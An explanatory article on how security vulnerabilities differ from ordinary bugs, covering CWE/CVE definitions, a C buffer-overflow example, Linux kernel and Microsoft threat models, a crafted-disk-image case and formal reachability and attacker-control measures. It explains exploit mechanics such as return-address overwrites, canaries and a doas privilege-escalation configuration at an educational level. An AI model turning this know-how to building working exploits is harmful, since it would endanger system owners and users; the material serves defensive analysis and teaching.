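# What distinguishes a security vulnerability from an ordinary software bug

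## What do "bug", "weakness" and "vulnerability" mean?

A software bug, or defect, is a mistake that makes a program behave differently from how its makers or users intended. A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security policy, the rules about who may read, change or stop what. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. A spreadsheet that rounds a total the wrong way may cost its owner money, but it doesn't give anyone access to anything. A mail server that runs commands hidden in an incoming message lets a stranger control the machine. A single wrong line of code can cause either kind of problem, and it is often impossible to tell which from that line alone.

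Few systems have a written security policy. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains the main catalogue of weakness types, says in its *CWE Glossary* that the policy is usually implicit in the code or in the programmer's assumptions. For example, nobody writes down that a web page must not read the photos on a visitor's phone, but any phone maker would treat it as a breach if a page did. Microsoft's 2008 blog post *What makes a bug a security bug?* uses the common shorthand for what such rules protect: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data stays intact) and availability (systems keep running). On that definition, a vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker compromise at least one of these properties.

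The term "attacker" also has to be defined, because no system can withstand every attacker. A threat model is a description of which attackers a system defends against, what they can already do, and what the system does not defend against. The makers of a home router might plan for attacks from anyone on the internet, but not for a burglar who opens up the device.

Attackers mostly act on a program through the data it reads. Attacker-controlled input is any value that an outsider can choose or influence, such as a network packet, a name in a web form, or the contents of a picture. This input can reach the program through a legitimate user. The Microsoft engineer pointed out that a user has every right to download a file, but the program that opens it must still treat the contents as untrusted. An exploit is the input, or the program that produces it, that an attacker uses to turn a vulnerability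 into a breach.

### Two public lists

A weakness is a type of flaw that can lead to a vulnerability in the right setting. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) catalogues these types. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 of them, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Some entries are broad, such as "Incorrect Calculation" (CWE-682), and others are narrow, such as a particular misuse of C's `sizeof` operator (CWE-467). Each entry describes a mistake in general terms, with examples and ways to detect or prevent it.

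The other list, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records particular cases. SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, is a weakness type numbered CWE-89. When someone publicly reports such a hole in a product, it gets its own CVE number, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary page from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. Authorised organisations, many of them the software's suppliers, assign the numbers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require each record to name at least one product that is or may be affected and to give the type or cause of the flaw, preferably as a CWE entry.

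The same rules contain the closest thing the field has to an official definition. A vulnerability is an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The definition also covers conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A condition with no security impact should not count, and the first example of an impact is "an increase in access for an attacker". Identifying such an increase requires comparing what a person could already do with what the flaw lets them do.

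The definition covers what someone *could* do, whether or not anyone has done it. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, and that the share attackers exploit was holding at about 1.4%. (Another count, by the site CVE.ICU, was 97,664 the next morning.) The definition also does not require a bug in the everyday sense, because the policy can fail even when the software works as its makers intended. The CVE Program accepts that a product can become vulnerable without any change to its code, for instance when faster computers make an old cryptographic algorithm breakable.

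People use these terms more loosely than the lists suggest. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, gives several definitions of *weakness*, including "poor coding practices" and a much broader one that covers any defect or characteristic that may lead to undesirable behaviour.

### A 16-byte buffer

The following routine, in C, copies a record into a buffer, which is a stretch of memory of fixed size.

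```c
void load_record(const unsigned char *rec)
{
    unsigned char buf[16];
    unsigned char len = rec[0];    /* first byte: length of the data */

    memcpy(buf, rec + 1, len);     /* copy that many bytes into buf */
    /* ... use buf ... */
}
```

The first byte of the record gives the length of the data that follows, and the routine uses that number without checking it. Data of up to 16 bytes fits in the buffer. But one byte can hold any value from 0 to 255, and C does not compare the length with the room available. A length of 17 puts one byte past the end of the buffer, and a length of 255 puts 239 bytes there. These bytes overwrite whatever is stored next to the buffer, which may be other variables or the address at which the program continues when the routine finishes. The C standard calls this undefined behaviour, meaning that it sets no requirements for what happens after such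 a write. The program may crash, produce wrong results or carry on as if nothing had happened.

One missing line would prevent all this:

```c
    if (len > sizeof buf) return;
```

Irena Bojanova of NIST developed the Bugs Framework, a formal scheme for describing a vulnerability as a chain of causes. *Bugs Framework (BF)* (Bojanova, 2024) gives several everyday words strict meanings. A *bug* is a defect in an operation's code or specification. A *fault* is a defect in the data an operation uses, such as a wrong size or a pointer (a stored memory address) that points to the wrong place. An operation with a bug or a fault produces an *error*, which becomes the fault for the next operation. The chain ends with a *final error*, which is undefined or exploitable behaviour. If an attacker exploits it, the result is a *security failure*, a violation of one of the system's security requirements.

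Bojanova writes each link as a cause and an operation that together lead to a consequence. The 16-byte routine, given a length above 16, comes out like this:

1. ⟨Missing Code, Verify⟩ → Inconsistent Value. The routine should compare the length with the size of the buffer and does not, so a length that disagrees with the buffer passes through.
2. ⟨Wrong Size, Reposition⟩ → Overbound Pointer. The copy moves forward through memory one byte at a time for as long as the length dictates, and passes the end of the buffer.
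3. ⟨Overbound Pointer, Write⟩ → Buffer Overflow. The copy writes there.

Only the first link in the chain contains a bug. The overflow happens inside the copying function, but that function does what its specification requires and would be harmless if given a sensible length. Bojanova therefore distinguishes between resolving a vulnerability and mitigating it. Adding the missing check resolves the vulnerability, because the chain can no longer start. Intervening later in the chain usually only mitigates it. For example, a guard that halts the program when it detects an overflow may stop an attacker from taking over, but the attacker can still crash the program whenever they like.

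Bojanova calls each link in the chain a weakness, meaning one occurrence in one program, whereas CWE entries are types of weakness. The CVE Program counts links that depend on each other as a single vulnerability, so the whole chain would get one CVE number.

Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160) was a severe vulnerability in the encryption library OpenSSL. Two computers with a secure connection could send each other small "heartbeat" messages, which the receiver had to echo back. Each message included a figure for its own length, and OpenSSL did not check that figure against the amount of data that had arrived. Unlike in the example, the destination had enough room but the source was too short, so the copy ran past the end of the message and sent up to 64 kilobytes of adjacent memory back to the attacker. The first two links match those of the 16-byte routine, but the final error is a read past the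 end instead of a write. The over-read could expose valuable data because the software had left passwords and private keys in memory without clearing them, which Bojanova describes as a second chain. A length check fixed the main chain by making OpenSSL silently ignore messages whose stated length exceeded their actual length.

Bojanova developed the scheme partly out of dissatisfaction with the two public lists. The US National Vulnerability Database, which attaches CWE labels to CVE records, files Heartbleed under "Out-of-bounds Read", which is the last link in the chain and omits the missing check. For CVE-2018-5907, the chain runs from missing input validation to an arithmetic overflow to a buffer overflow, but the database lists only the arithmetic overflow. Students and machines that learn from these labels will therefore sometimes learn a consequence of the original mistake instead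 of the mistake itself.

### Three origins for one length byte

The chain shows how the 16-byte routine goes wrong, but not whether the result is a vulnerability. That depends on where the record comes from, which can't be determined from the routine alone because it receives only the record's address in memory.

Suppose first that the records sit in a table compiled into the program, so the developers chose every length. If one entry has a length of 20, the program writes four bytes too far each time it loads that entry, which is a bug, perhaps a serious one. But an outsider can't choose the length without changing the program, and anyone who can do that already controls everything it does. The Microsoft post gives a smaller example, borrowed from Michael Howard. A line that writes to a fixed position just past the end of a three-byte array is a bug but not a security bug, because the attacker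 controls nothing. If the line took the position from incoming data, it would be a security bug.

One reader of the post asked whether this assumes that nobody can combine the fixed stray write with some other flaw. It does, and it also misses a simpler case, which the compiled-in table shows. An attacker may only need to control when the faulty code runs. If a remote user can make the program load the bad entry on request, and the program then crashes, that user can shut down a service for everyone else without controlling any of the data.

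Suppose the records instead come from a configuration file that only the administrator can write. To set the length, an outsider would first have to become the administrator, and on most machines an administrator can already replace the program. The overflow gives no additional access, so it is again usually considered an ordinary bug. That conclusion is easier to overturn than the one about the table. It is wrong if the program runs with powers that the administrator is not supposed to have, as on a device whose manufacturer locks its owner out of some functions, or if a web form copies a visitor's text into the file. MITRE's glossary has an old term for the mistake in the web form case, "modification of assumed-immutable data", which means that the developer wrongly believes an adversary cannot influence certain data.

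In the last setting, the record arrives in a network packet. Anyone who can send a packet can now choose the length and the bytes that follow it, which control how far the write runs and what it puts in memory. They can probably at least crash the program. Whether they can also run their own commands depends on what lies next to the buffer and on the machine's defences. Either outcome violates the policy of practically any networked system, so this is a vulnerability, and in a publicly available product it would normally receive a CVE number.

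The routine is the same in all three settings, and so is the chain of errors whenever a length exceeds 16. The weakness type "Out-of-bounds Write" (CWE-787) fits each of them. Whether the missing check is a vulnerability depends on who can choose the length or trigger the copy, and on what that person could already do. If every length in the compiled-in table is 16 or less, the missing check does no harm, but a colleague who later reuses the routine to read packets creates a vulnerability without changing its code.

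### The question about AI

To judge the 16-byte routine, a reader must understand C well enough to follow the length byte to the overflow, and must also understand who might supply that byte and what they would gain. Language models learn both from text, some of which is about attacks, and developers who fear misuse may filter that part out of the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the weights of a model in autumn 2026. But Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, described that model as a further-trained successor on the same base as an earlier one, so the case doesn't test what happens when developers filter the text a base model first learns from. If the ability to tell a vulnerability from an ordinary bug comes from security writing, a model trained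 on thoroughly filtered text would lack it, and would write and review code without noticing which mistakes are dangerous. If the ability comes with a general understanding of programs, the model would keep it, along with whatever use an attacker could make of it.

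## How does a trust boundary turn a bug into a vulnerability?

The 16-byte routine became a vulnerability when a stranger could choose the length byte. That byte then crossed what security engineers call a *trust boundary*, a line in a system where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. A mail server has one at its network connection, because anyone can send it a message and the program that reads the message can do things the sender can't. An operating system has one between users' programs and the kernel, the core that manages memory and hardware for all programs.

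A flaw is a vulnerability if it lets someone on the less trusted side of a boundary do something the boundary should prevent. If they could do the same thing without the flaw, it is an ordinary bug, however alarming it looks. Organisations that receive many bug reports have had to write down what each party is allowed to do.

### Tests at Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's *Definition of a Security Vulnerability*, an early guide to how its response centre sorted reports, defined a vulnerability much as the company's 2008 blog post did, as a product weakness that could let an attacker compromise integrity, availability or confidentiality. Once engineers had reproduced a problem, they asked whether it met this definition and whether it violated the product's security policy, that is, whether it broke the product's "security boundary". Microsoft could still fix a bug that did not meet the definition,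 but in a later service pack or version and without a security bulletin.

Several of Microsoft's examples compare what a flaw lets someone do with what they could already do. A flaw that lets an ordinary user change the permissions on any file is a vulnerability, but one that lets an administrator do so is not, because administrators can do that anyway. Another example depends on what the developers intended. A mistake that makes a 256-bit cipher discard half its key is a vulnerability, but choosing a weak 40-bit cipher is not, because that is a design decision. Microsoft's definition was narrower here than the CVE Program's current one, which can also cover software that works as its developers intended.

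The second question excludes some flaws that look like security holes. When a standard Windows user tries to do something that requires administrator rights, Windows asks for an administrator's password. When an administrator tries the same thing, Windows only asks for confirmation. Microsoft did not count bypassing the confirmation prompt as a vulnerability, because it did not consider the prompt a security boundary. In the source code, both prompts control a program's access to powerful operations, so a programmer would need Microsoft's account of its security promises to know that only bypassing the password prompt is a breach.

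For Windows, Microsoft has since reworded the questions to ask whether a flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether the flaw is severe enough to justify an update. It still treats administrators in much the same way. In its severity guide, Microsoft classes exploitable memory corruption as a security problem if non-administrators can reach the code, and treats administrator scenarios as reliability issues "by definition".

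Google's *What is a security vulnerability?* asks reporters to explain why a behaviour is dangerous and how it affects the application in practice, in effect to describe an attack, rather than offering another definition. Letting strangers upload files may be a vulnerability in one website, but it is the purpose of Google Drive. Even running commands as root, the Linux administrator account with full control of the system, may be a service that a company offers its users. Google also warns against confusing an attack's consequences with its prerequisites. Someone who can already run code on a user's machine can steal the user's passwords, so the theft doesn't show a second flaw.

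Boundaries also matter between the parts of one program. In *What is a Security Bug?*, the software developer Michael Sweet (2026) objected to reports that blame a library (code that other programs call) for its callers' mistakes. If a developer passes a null pointer to a function that forbids one, the developer caused the fault, not an attacker, and any vulnerability is in the application rather than the library. Sweet applied the same argument to denial of service. He argued that a library that uses a lot of memory to load a huge file isn't vulnerable, because how much memory is reasonable depends on the server that calls it.

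Sweet made an exception for crashes caused by errors such as buffer overflows, which deserve a CVE because they can be exploitable in unpredictable ways. Such an overflow also does no harm until a caller passes hostile data, but a library's developers can't see all its callers, so it is safer to assume that one of them will. Sweet also thought that incentives distort the reports, since researchers increasingly need published CVEs or bounties to justify their time. Developers have an incentive too, because each security update creates an emergency for them.

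### The Linux kernel threat model

In May 2026, Linux kernel developers adopted a written threat model drafted by Willy Tarreau. It is unusually explicit about what the kernel does and does not protect.

*The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the kernel's documentation, starts with the protections users can expect under default settings. Unprivileged users can protect their stored files, their programs' memory and their communications from other unprivileged users. Other protections limit what users can do without certain *capabilities*, the named portions into which Linux divides an administrator's power. A user without elevated capabilities, such as the very broad `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, must not be able to alter the kernel's memory or configuration, grant capabilities they lack, or crash or hang the system. A user without `CAP_NET_ADMIN` must not be able to intercept other users' network traffic.

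A bug that lets someone break one of these promises is a vulnerability. A crash in a spreadsheet program may only annoy its user, but a kernel crash that any logged-in user can trigger is a vulnerability because it stops everyone else from using the machine.

If a bug allows a violation only after another violation has happened, the kernel developers call it a "weakness". (In the CWE catalogue, the word means a type of flaw.) For example, Linux places its code and data at unpredictable memory addresses, so that an attacker who has found a buffer overflow doesn't know which address to target. A second bug that reveals an address removes this obstacle, but the address alone doesn't let the attacker read anyone's files or change the kernel. The developers want such leaks reported and fixed, but they don't count them as vulnerabilities. They treat bypasses of other hardening measures (extra defences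 that make attacks harder) the same way when nobody can show a route to an actual exploit.

This keeps one attack from counting as several vulnerabilities, but it can understate the value of a leak, since an attacker who already has the overflow may need the leaked address. Microsoft's early guide likewise did not count a flaw that reveals where a file is stored as a vulnerability. Microsoft noted that such a flaw could help an attacker who also had a real vulnerability, and said it had sometimes patched these flaws anyway.

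The other exclusions mostly concern who has to do what before the bug appears:

- **Actions by root.** If root writes to a privileged device and the kernel crashes, that is an ordinary bug. Root can already shut the machine down.
- **Crafted file-system images.** These are disks, or files that stand in for disks, whose contents someone has corrupted on purpose.
- **Fake USB devices.** A driver may misbehave when a device pretends to be a different one or reports values outside its documented range. The developers treat that as a regular bug, because they wrote the driver for devices that follow the specification.
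- **Unrealistic attacks.** One example is building a fully working keyboard emulator in order to retrieve seven uninitialised bytes.
- **Missing argument checks with no immediate consequence.** The 16-byte routine would fall under this heading if every length in its compiled-in table were 16 or less.

Bugs that affect only outdated kernels are also out of scope, as are physical attacks, unless the administrator has configured the machine to resist such attacks. The rules on images and devices do not apply to drivers documented as hardened against hostile input.

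The exclusion for root is harder to justify on machines in lockdown mode. *Unmaintained filesystems as a threat vector* (Corbet, 2023) reports a discussion in which the developer Demi Marie Obenour pointed out that this Linux mode aims to stop even root from compromising the kernel. On such a machine, a crafted disk image could give root a power that root isn't supposed to have. The 2026 threat model nevertheless excludes anything root does in the main system, with no exception for lockdown.

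### Why the developers wrote it down

The kernel's security team receives reports on a private mailing list. According to Tarreau, quoted in Willison (2026), the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier, then around ten a week over the following year, when the increase was "only AI slop". By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers. The team also began to get duplicate reports every day, as different people found the same bug, sometimes with slightly different tools.

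A report could describe a real bug and still not belong with the kernel's security team. In *Documentation*, a set of changes to the kernel's guides, Tarreau (2026) wrote that most bugs sent to the team were regular bugs, which reporters had misclassified because they didn't know the threat model. Tarreau attributed the extra reports to automated tools that find bugs in random parts of the kernel. This suggests that people and their tools had become good at finding real faults in kernel code, but not equally good at telling which ones crossed a trust boundary. However, Tarreau published no count, and the team was judging the reports by rules it had not yet written down in one place.

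When an ordinary bug is misclassified as a security bug, the team handles it in private, so fewer people see the proposed fix and they are more likely to miss a legitimate use that it breaks. The team wanted to reserve the list for urgent, easily exploited bugs that give an attacker a power they shouldn't have on a correctly configured production system. It also asked people to treat any bug found with AI help as public, because several researchers tended to find the same bug at about the same time, often on the same day.

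Tarreau's first attempt, in April, was a single long paragraph that excluded any issue requiring the reporter "to first undermine the system they are attacking". Greg KH (2026), a senior maintainer, asked in *Documentation* for a list and suggested that it would eventually need its own document. Tarreau worried that nobody would follow a link to it. Greg KH answered that AI tools are good at following links, and hoped that a written model would stop scanning tools from "hallucinating crazy situations". Tarreau replied that the developers still wanted to hear about the excluded bugs, but without involving the security list.

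Tarreau posted a first full draft on 1 May, and Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, accepted the finished version on 12 May. The promise about altering or crashing the kernel at first covered every user without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Two days later Corbet narrowed it to users without any elevated capabilities, because other capabilities also confer an administrator's power (Linux kernel documentation change history, 2026). He then sent the text on quickly, hoping that some bug reporters might read it (Corbet, 2026, *Updating the security-bugs document*).

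### A crafted disk image

Mounting a disk attaches its contents to the system so that programs can open its files. The kernel must first read the disk's internal tables, which contain lengths and positions much like the length byte in the 16-byte routine. In ordinary language, a disk that an attacker has filled with false lengths is hostile input.

The researcher Attila Szász found that Linux mishandled such a disk in HFS+, an old Apple format. Mounting a crafted image made the kernel write past the end of a buffer. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, registered the flaw in March 2025 as CVE-2025-0927. NVD's *CVE-2025-0927* records that Canonical labelled it an out-of-bounds write, the same weakness type as in the 16-byte routine, and rated the possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability as high. The kernel's CVE team then took over the number and rejected it because,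 in the team's view, only someone with `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` can mount this kind of filesystem, even if that person delegates the task.

Ubuntu fixed the bug anyway. In *Linux kernel*, a thread on a public security mailing list, Solar Designer (2025) quoted Ubuntu's explanation that it ships a rule letting users at the console mount removable media automatically. The same message quoted an advisory describing a working exploit that let a user in an active session on Ubuntu 22.04 gain higher privileges.

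McVittie (2025) explained in *Linux kernel* how an ordinary user gets past the kernel's privilege check. Desktop systems include a service, udisks2, that mounts disks for users. By default, anyone logged in at the machine may ask it to mount a USB stick, because people expect a stick to work when they plug it in. Internal disks usually require an administrator's password. The kernel's check still works, but on a desktop it no longer keeps an untrusted person's data away from the filesystem code.

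The HFS+ flaw should therefore count as a vulnerability on a system that mounts removable media automatically, because it gives an ordinary user powers that the system is supposed to withhold. The attacker may not need an account, since something that looks like a USB charger can contain a filesystem, according to a warning quoted in Corbet's 2023 article. McVittie noted that untrusted users normally log in to servers remotely, and that the default rules then usually require an administrator's password or refuse the mount. The same kernel bug may be a vulnerability on a laptop but not on a server in a locked room.

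The kernel team's verdict is compatible with Ubuntu's if each applies to a different product. Solar Designer suggested assigning such CVEs to the distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Ubuntu) instead of the kernel. That would fit the facts better than rejecting them, because the US database leaves rejected entries out of its search results by default, even though other distributions may have the same problem. The kernel team was also inconsistent. Szasz (2025), in *Linux kernel*, complained in October 2025 that the team, which assigns CVE numbers broadly, had registered a batch of HFS and HFS+ flaws that also required malformed filesystems.

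How a distribution should respond to the risk is less clear. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, argued in 2023 that distributors should change how their systems behave. Wong's *misc*, a change to the tools for another filesystem, bcachefs, turned off automatic mounting for that format, but Wong warned that a user could still insert a malicious USB stick and press the mount button. Solar Designer proposed allowing only the formats common on removable media. Yet Corbet reported that almost no Linux filesystem, even a well-maintained one, withstands deliberate corruption. Checksums catch accidental damage, but an attacker can compute correct checksums for the false data.

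The kernel developers also exclude bugs that a filesystem check would detect before mounting. The check protects users only if the distribution runs it on every disk, including those marked as clean, which Solar Designer considered impractical. Corbet concluded that safe mounting would almost certainly require isolation, such as running the filesystem code in a virtual machine, which would be slower. Until a distribution isolates mounting, it is promising its users a level of safety that the kernel developers haven't promised.

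The exclusion of fake USB devices leads to a similar dispute. Greg KH thought only Android cared about them. Obenour (2026), in *Documentation*, replied that ChromeOS does too, and that tools such as Cellebrite's commonly attack the kernel through USB. Tarreau answered that the developers currently trust the hardware the kernel runs on, but accepted that there could be valid reasons to disagree. So real attacks on a flaw don't change its classification if the project has placed the attacker outside its threat model.

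### What the code shows

These verdicts depend partly on what is visible in the software and partly on what the developers have decided to promise. A careful reader can trace a length value from the disk to the overflow and find the check for `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` on the way. The rule that lets desktop users mount a USB stick is also in a file anyone can read, although it belongs to a different project.

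| Case | What a reader can find in the software | What the developers decided |
|---|---|---|
| Root crashes the kernel | The operation requires root's powers | The kernel doesn't have to defend itself against root |
| A crafted image causes an overflow | The length comes from the disk, and mounting requires a privilege | The administrator answers for the disk's contents |
| A fake USB device confuses a driver | The driver relies on values from the device | Drivers may assume that hardware follows its specification |
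| A bug reveals a kernel address | The address reaches an unprivileged user | Knowing an address is not a breach |
| An attacker bypasses a hardening measure | The measure fails | The measure is an extra defence, not a guarantee |

Code can provide some evidence of these decisions. If a driver checks every value from a device, its programmer probably distrusts devices. But a missing check is ambiguous, because the programmer may have forgotten it or considered it unnecessary.

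The developers can also change their reasons without changing the code. In May 2026 the threat model excluded crafted images on the assumption that the administrator controls the storage medium, which is untrue of a USB stick that a stranger has left in a car park. The current text still excludes them, but on the grounds that mounting is a privileged operation and the administrator is responsible for whatever they mount. This reason also covers automatic mounting, which is treated as the administrator's choice.

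*Security bugs*, the Linux kernel documentation's guide for people who report flaws, now addresses AI tools that don't take these decisions into account. It says that many AI-generated reports misunderstand the threat model and invent theoretical consequences, and it tells reporters to have their assistant read the threat model first. The developers of Landlock, a Linux feature for restricting what programs can do, adopted the idea in July 2026. The patch *landlock* adds a threat model written partly for AI agents, though its author wasn't sure it would work.

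## Can the difference be defined from program behaviour alone?

The Linux and Microsoft verdicts depended on promises developers made in prose. Researchers in formal methods, the field that proves facts about programs mathematically, have looked for definitions that rely less on such promises. They start from *program semantics*, what a program does on every possible input. If such a definition worked, a tool could separate vulnerabilities from other bugs by analysing the code alone.

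The first step is to split the program's input in two. "Input" here means anything that can differ between runs, including network packets, random numbers, leftover memory contents and the addresses where the operating system places data. Let *a* be the part the attacker controls and *x* be the rest.

### Bugs that need luck

Ordinary bug-finding tools check whether a bug is *reachable*, meaning that some *a* and some *x* together trigger it. In symbolic execution, a common technique, the tool treats the inputs as unknowns, follows a path through the program and collects the conditions the inputs must meet to take that path. A solver then either finds values that satisfy those conditions or shows that none exist. Any values it finds do trigger the bug, but the solver chooses *x* as well as *a*, as if the attacker could also pick the random numbers.

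*Introducing robust reachability* (Girol, Farinier and Bardin, 2022) illustrates the problem with a program that writes the letter "a" into an eight-byte buffer as many times as the attacker chooses. A long enough run of letters overwrites the return address, which tells the program where to continue when the function finishes. Compilers can guard against this with a *canary*, a random value that the program stores between the buffer and the return address and checks before the function returns. The overflow replaces a 32-bit canary with four letters "a", so the attack works only if the canary already had that value, which has a chance of about 1 in 4.3 billion. Two symbolic execution tools, angr and BINSEC, still reported the protected program as vulnerable. The attack is reachable, but no attacker could rely on it.

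The researchers proposed a stricter test. A bug is *robustly reachable* if the attacker can choose a single *a* that triggers it for every *x*. In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is some" and ∀ means "for every", the two tests differ by one symbol:

- Reachable: ∃*a* ∃*x*, the program run on (*a*, *x*) reaches the bug.
- Robustly reachable: ∃*a* ∀*x*, the program run on (*a*, *x*) reaches the bug.

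They tried both tests on a real flaw in doas, a utility that grants users higher privileges according to a configuration file. When doas failed to parse a user name, it left the user's ID unset and used whatever number was in memory. The ordinary test found that an attacker could become root if the stack, which holds functions' local variables, started at a certain place and a certain memory address held the attacker's group number, but nobody can arrange those conditions. The robust test took less than ten seconds to find a configuration file that gives the attacker root access every time. Its first line denies access to the attacker, which puts the attacker's ID into memory. Its second line permits a user who doesn't exist, so doas leaves the old ID in place and grants access to the attacker. An administrator could cause this by mistyping a name.

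On 46 test problems, ordinary symbolic execution gave 30 correct answers and 16 false alarms, in which the bug needed a favourable value of *x*. The best robust version gave 44 correct answers and no false alarms, and ran out of time or memory on the other two. To get this result, the tool had to analyse several paths together. If a program branches on *x* but reaches the bug on both branches, neither path alone covers every *x*, but the two together do.

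### Measuring the luck

The robust test is all or nothing, which makes it too strict for some bugs. Suppose *a* and *x* are 32-bit numbers and *x* is random. The table shows four bugs, with the attacker's chance of success in the last column.

| The program crashes when | Reachable | Robustly reachable | Chance with the best *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* equals *x* | Yes | No | About 1 in 4.3 billion |
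| the only bit set in both *a* and *x* is the last one | Yes | No | 1 in 2, with *a* = 1 |
| *a* differs from *x* | Yes | No | All but about 1 in 4.3 billion |
| *a* exceeds 1000 | Yes | Yes | Always |

The first and third bugs get the same result on both tests, although an attack almost never works on one and almost always works on the other. *Quantitative Robustness for Vulnerability Assessment* (Girol, Lacombe and Bardin, 2024) therefore defines *quantitative robustness*, the measure in the last column. For each *a*, some fraction of the possible values of *x* leads to the bug, and quantitative robustness is the highest of these fractions.

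Simpler ways of counting give misleading results. If a program crashes only when *a* is 7, the share of all inputs that crash it is tiny, but an attacker who knows about the bug will send 7 every time. Counting the values of *x* for which some *a* triggers the bug would give the first bug in the table a score of 100%, because every *x* has a matching *a*. That score is too high because the attacker has to choose *a* without knowing which *x* will come up.

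The new measure, quantitative robustness, separated bugs that had the same results on the two yes-or-no tests, reachability and robust reachability. In a benchmark of 39 reachable targets, none was robustly reachable. Two had a quantitative robustness above 20%, ten were between one in a million and 20%, and the other 27 were below one in a million.

The calculation assumes that every *x* is equally likely, which is often untrue. *Inference of Robust Reachability Constraints* (Sellami, Girol et al., 2024) describes a memory-copying function that writes 32 bytes too many, but only when both buffers start at addresses divisible by 32. If all addresses were equally likely, that would happen about once in 1,024 runs, but compilers tend to place buffers at round addresses, so the real rate is probably higher. The paper's tool reports the condition on *x* under which the attack always works, in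 this case that both addresses are divisible by 32, instead of a percentage. An engineer who knows the machine can then judge how often the condition holds.

The definitions also assume that the attacker must choose *a* before *x* is known and gets one attempt. If another flaw, such as an address leak, reveals *x* beforehand, the attacker can set *a* equal to *x* and be certain of causing the crash. Girol and colleagues excluded such interactive attacks because current solvers can't handle the extra logical step. None of three solvers could prove within an hour that every 32-bit number can be produced by flipping the last bit of another.

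### Two overflows with 40 possible sizes

A bug that an attacker can trigger every time may still be of little use to them. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) studies how much the attacker can influence what happens once the bug occurs. Its main example is a short C program with two buffer overflows. The program receives a message and a separate value for its length, both chosen by the attacker. It is meant to remove a 40-byte header and copy the rest into a 256-byte buffer.

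The first overflow happens when the stated length is below 40. The program subtracts 40, and because the variable can't hold a negative number, the result wraps around to a value between 2⁶⁴ − 40 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. The program then tries to copy about 18 billion gigabytes and crashes.

The second happens when the stated length is above 296. The program skips the subtraction and never sets the copy size, so it uses whatever value is already in that memory location. An earlier function has left the first eight bytes of the attacker's message there, after checking only that they represent a number no greater than 296. The attacker can therefore choose any size from 257 to 296 and overwrite up to 40 bytes beyond the buffer with data from the message. That may be enough to replace the return address and take control of the program.

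Both flaws are stack buffer overflows, and both give the attacker 40 possible sizes. A tool that reports only the type of error would give the same result for both.

*Taint tracking*, which marks outside data and everything the program computes from it as tainted, doesn't help either, because the copy size is tainted in both cases. Taint is also a poor measure of how much influence the attacker has. If a program rejects input numbers below 0 and then those above 0, any number it accepts must be 0, but that number is still tainted. Along a single path through a program, the attacker can't change an untainted variable, but may or may not be able to change a tainted one.

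Lacombe and Bardin based their alternative on the *domain of control*, the set of values that a variable can take at a given point in the program for some input. They used it to define several degrees of control:

- **Weak control** means that the variable can take at least two values.
- **Strong control** means that it can take every value its type allows.
- **Quantitative control** compares the number of values it can take with the number its type allows, on a logarithmic scale.
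- **Weighted control** adds up the weights of the values it can take and divides the total by the weights of all the values its type allows. An expert chooses the weights according to how dangerous each value is.

The attacker has weak but not strong control over both overflows. Quantitative control is also the same for both, because the measure depends only on how many values there are. To separate the two, the researchers gave an overflow of *n* bytes a weight proportional to 1/*n*, reasoning that the memory just past a buffer is more predictable and often holds something useful to an attacker. The second overflow then scores about 0.084 and the first almost exactly 0.

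Their algorithm, Shrink and Split, finds the domain of control from one input known to trigger the bug. It uses symbolic execution to collect the conditions along that input's path, and a solver to find the smallest and largest values the variable can take. It then checks whether every value in between is possible. If the solver finds an impossible value, the algorithm splits the range there and repeats the process on each part. The result is a readable list of ranges, although it can omit values that the attacker could obtain through a different path.

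The researchers compared the scores with their own manual analysis of 15 flaws, two from the example and 13 from real software. Weighted control put all 15 in the same class (low, medium or high) as the manual analysis. Quantitative control did so for seven. CVSS, the standard severity score, matched the manual analysis for six of the 12 flaws that had a CVSS score. The tool also showed that earlier analysts had overrated one flaw in U-Boot, a program that starts up embedded devices.

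One of the real flaws, in the audio decoder faad2, shows why counting the values an attacker can choose fails. The flaw lets an attacker set a pointer that determines which code runs next to almost any value. But the new value comes from a text string, which can't contain zero bytes, and every valid address on 64-bit Linux starts with two of them. Every address the attacker can choose therefore crashes the program. The flaw scored 0.97 out of 1 for quantitative control and 0 for weighted control.

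The perfect match is weaker evidence because the same two people chose the weights, set the thresholds between classes and did the manual analysis, though they found that similar weight functions gave equivalent results. They also ran the tool, with almost no human help, on 26 memory errors in larger programs. For 9 of the 11 out-of-bounds writes that had a CVSS score, the tool's score was close to it. This agreement is weak support, since their first experiment had found CVSS unreliable.

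The weights also reintroduce the security judgement that the formal approach was supposed to replace. Treating a 40-byte overflow as worse than an enormous one reflects a concern about attackers taking over the machine, not anything in the C program. For someone running a service that must never stop, a guaranteed crash may be just as bad. Girol and colleagues treated a flaw that let an attacker force U-Boot to copy more than four gigabytes as a critical denial-of-service problem, but with weights of 1/*n*, a copy of that size would count for almost nothing. Lacombe and Bardin acknowledged that an expert has to choose the weights, and saw this as a possible advantage because each project can adapt them to its needs.

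### Leaks that show only in a comparison

A write past the end of a buffer is visible in a single run of the program, but a leak of secret information may not be. If a program prints the number 1, nobody can tell from the output whether the number depends on a password. Finding out requires running the program again with a different password and seeing whether the output changes.

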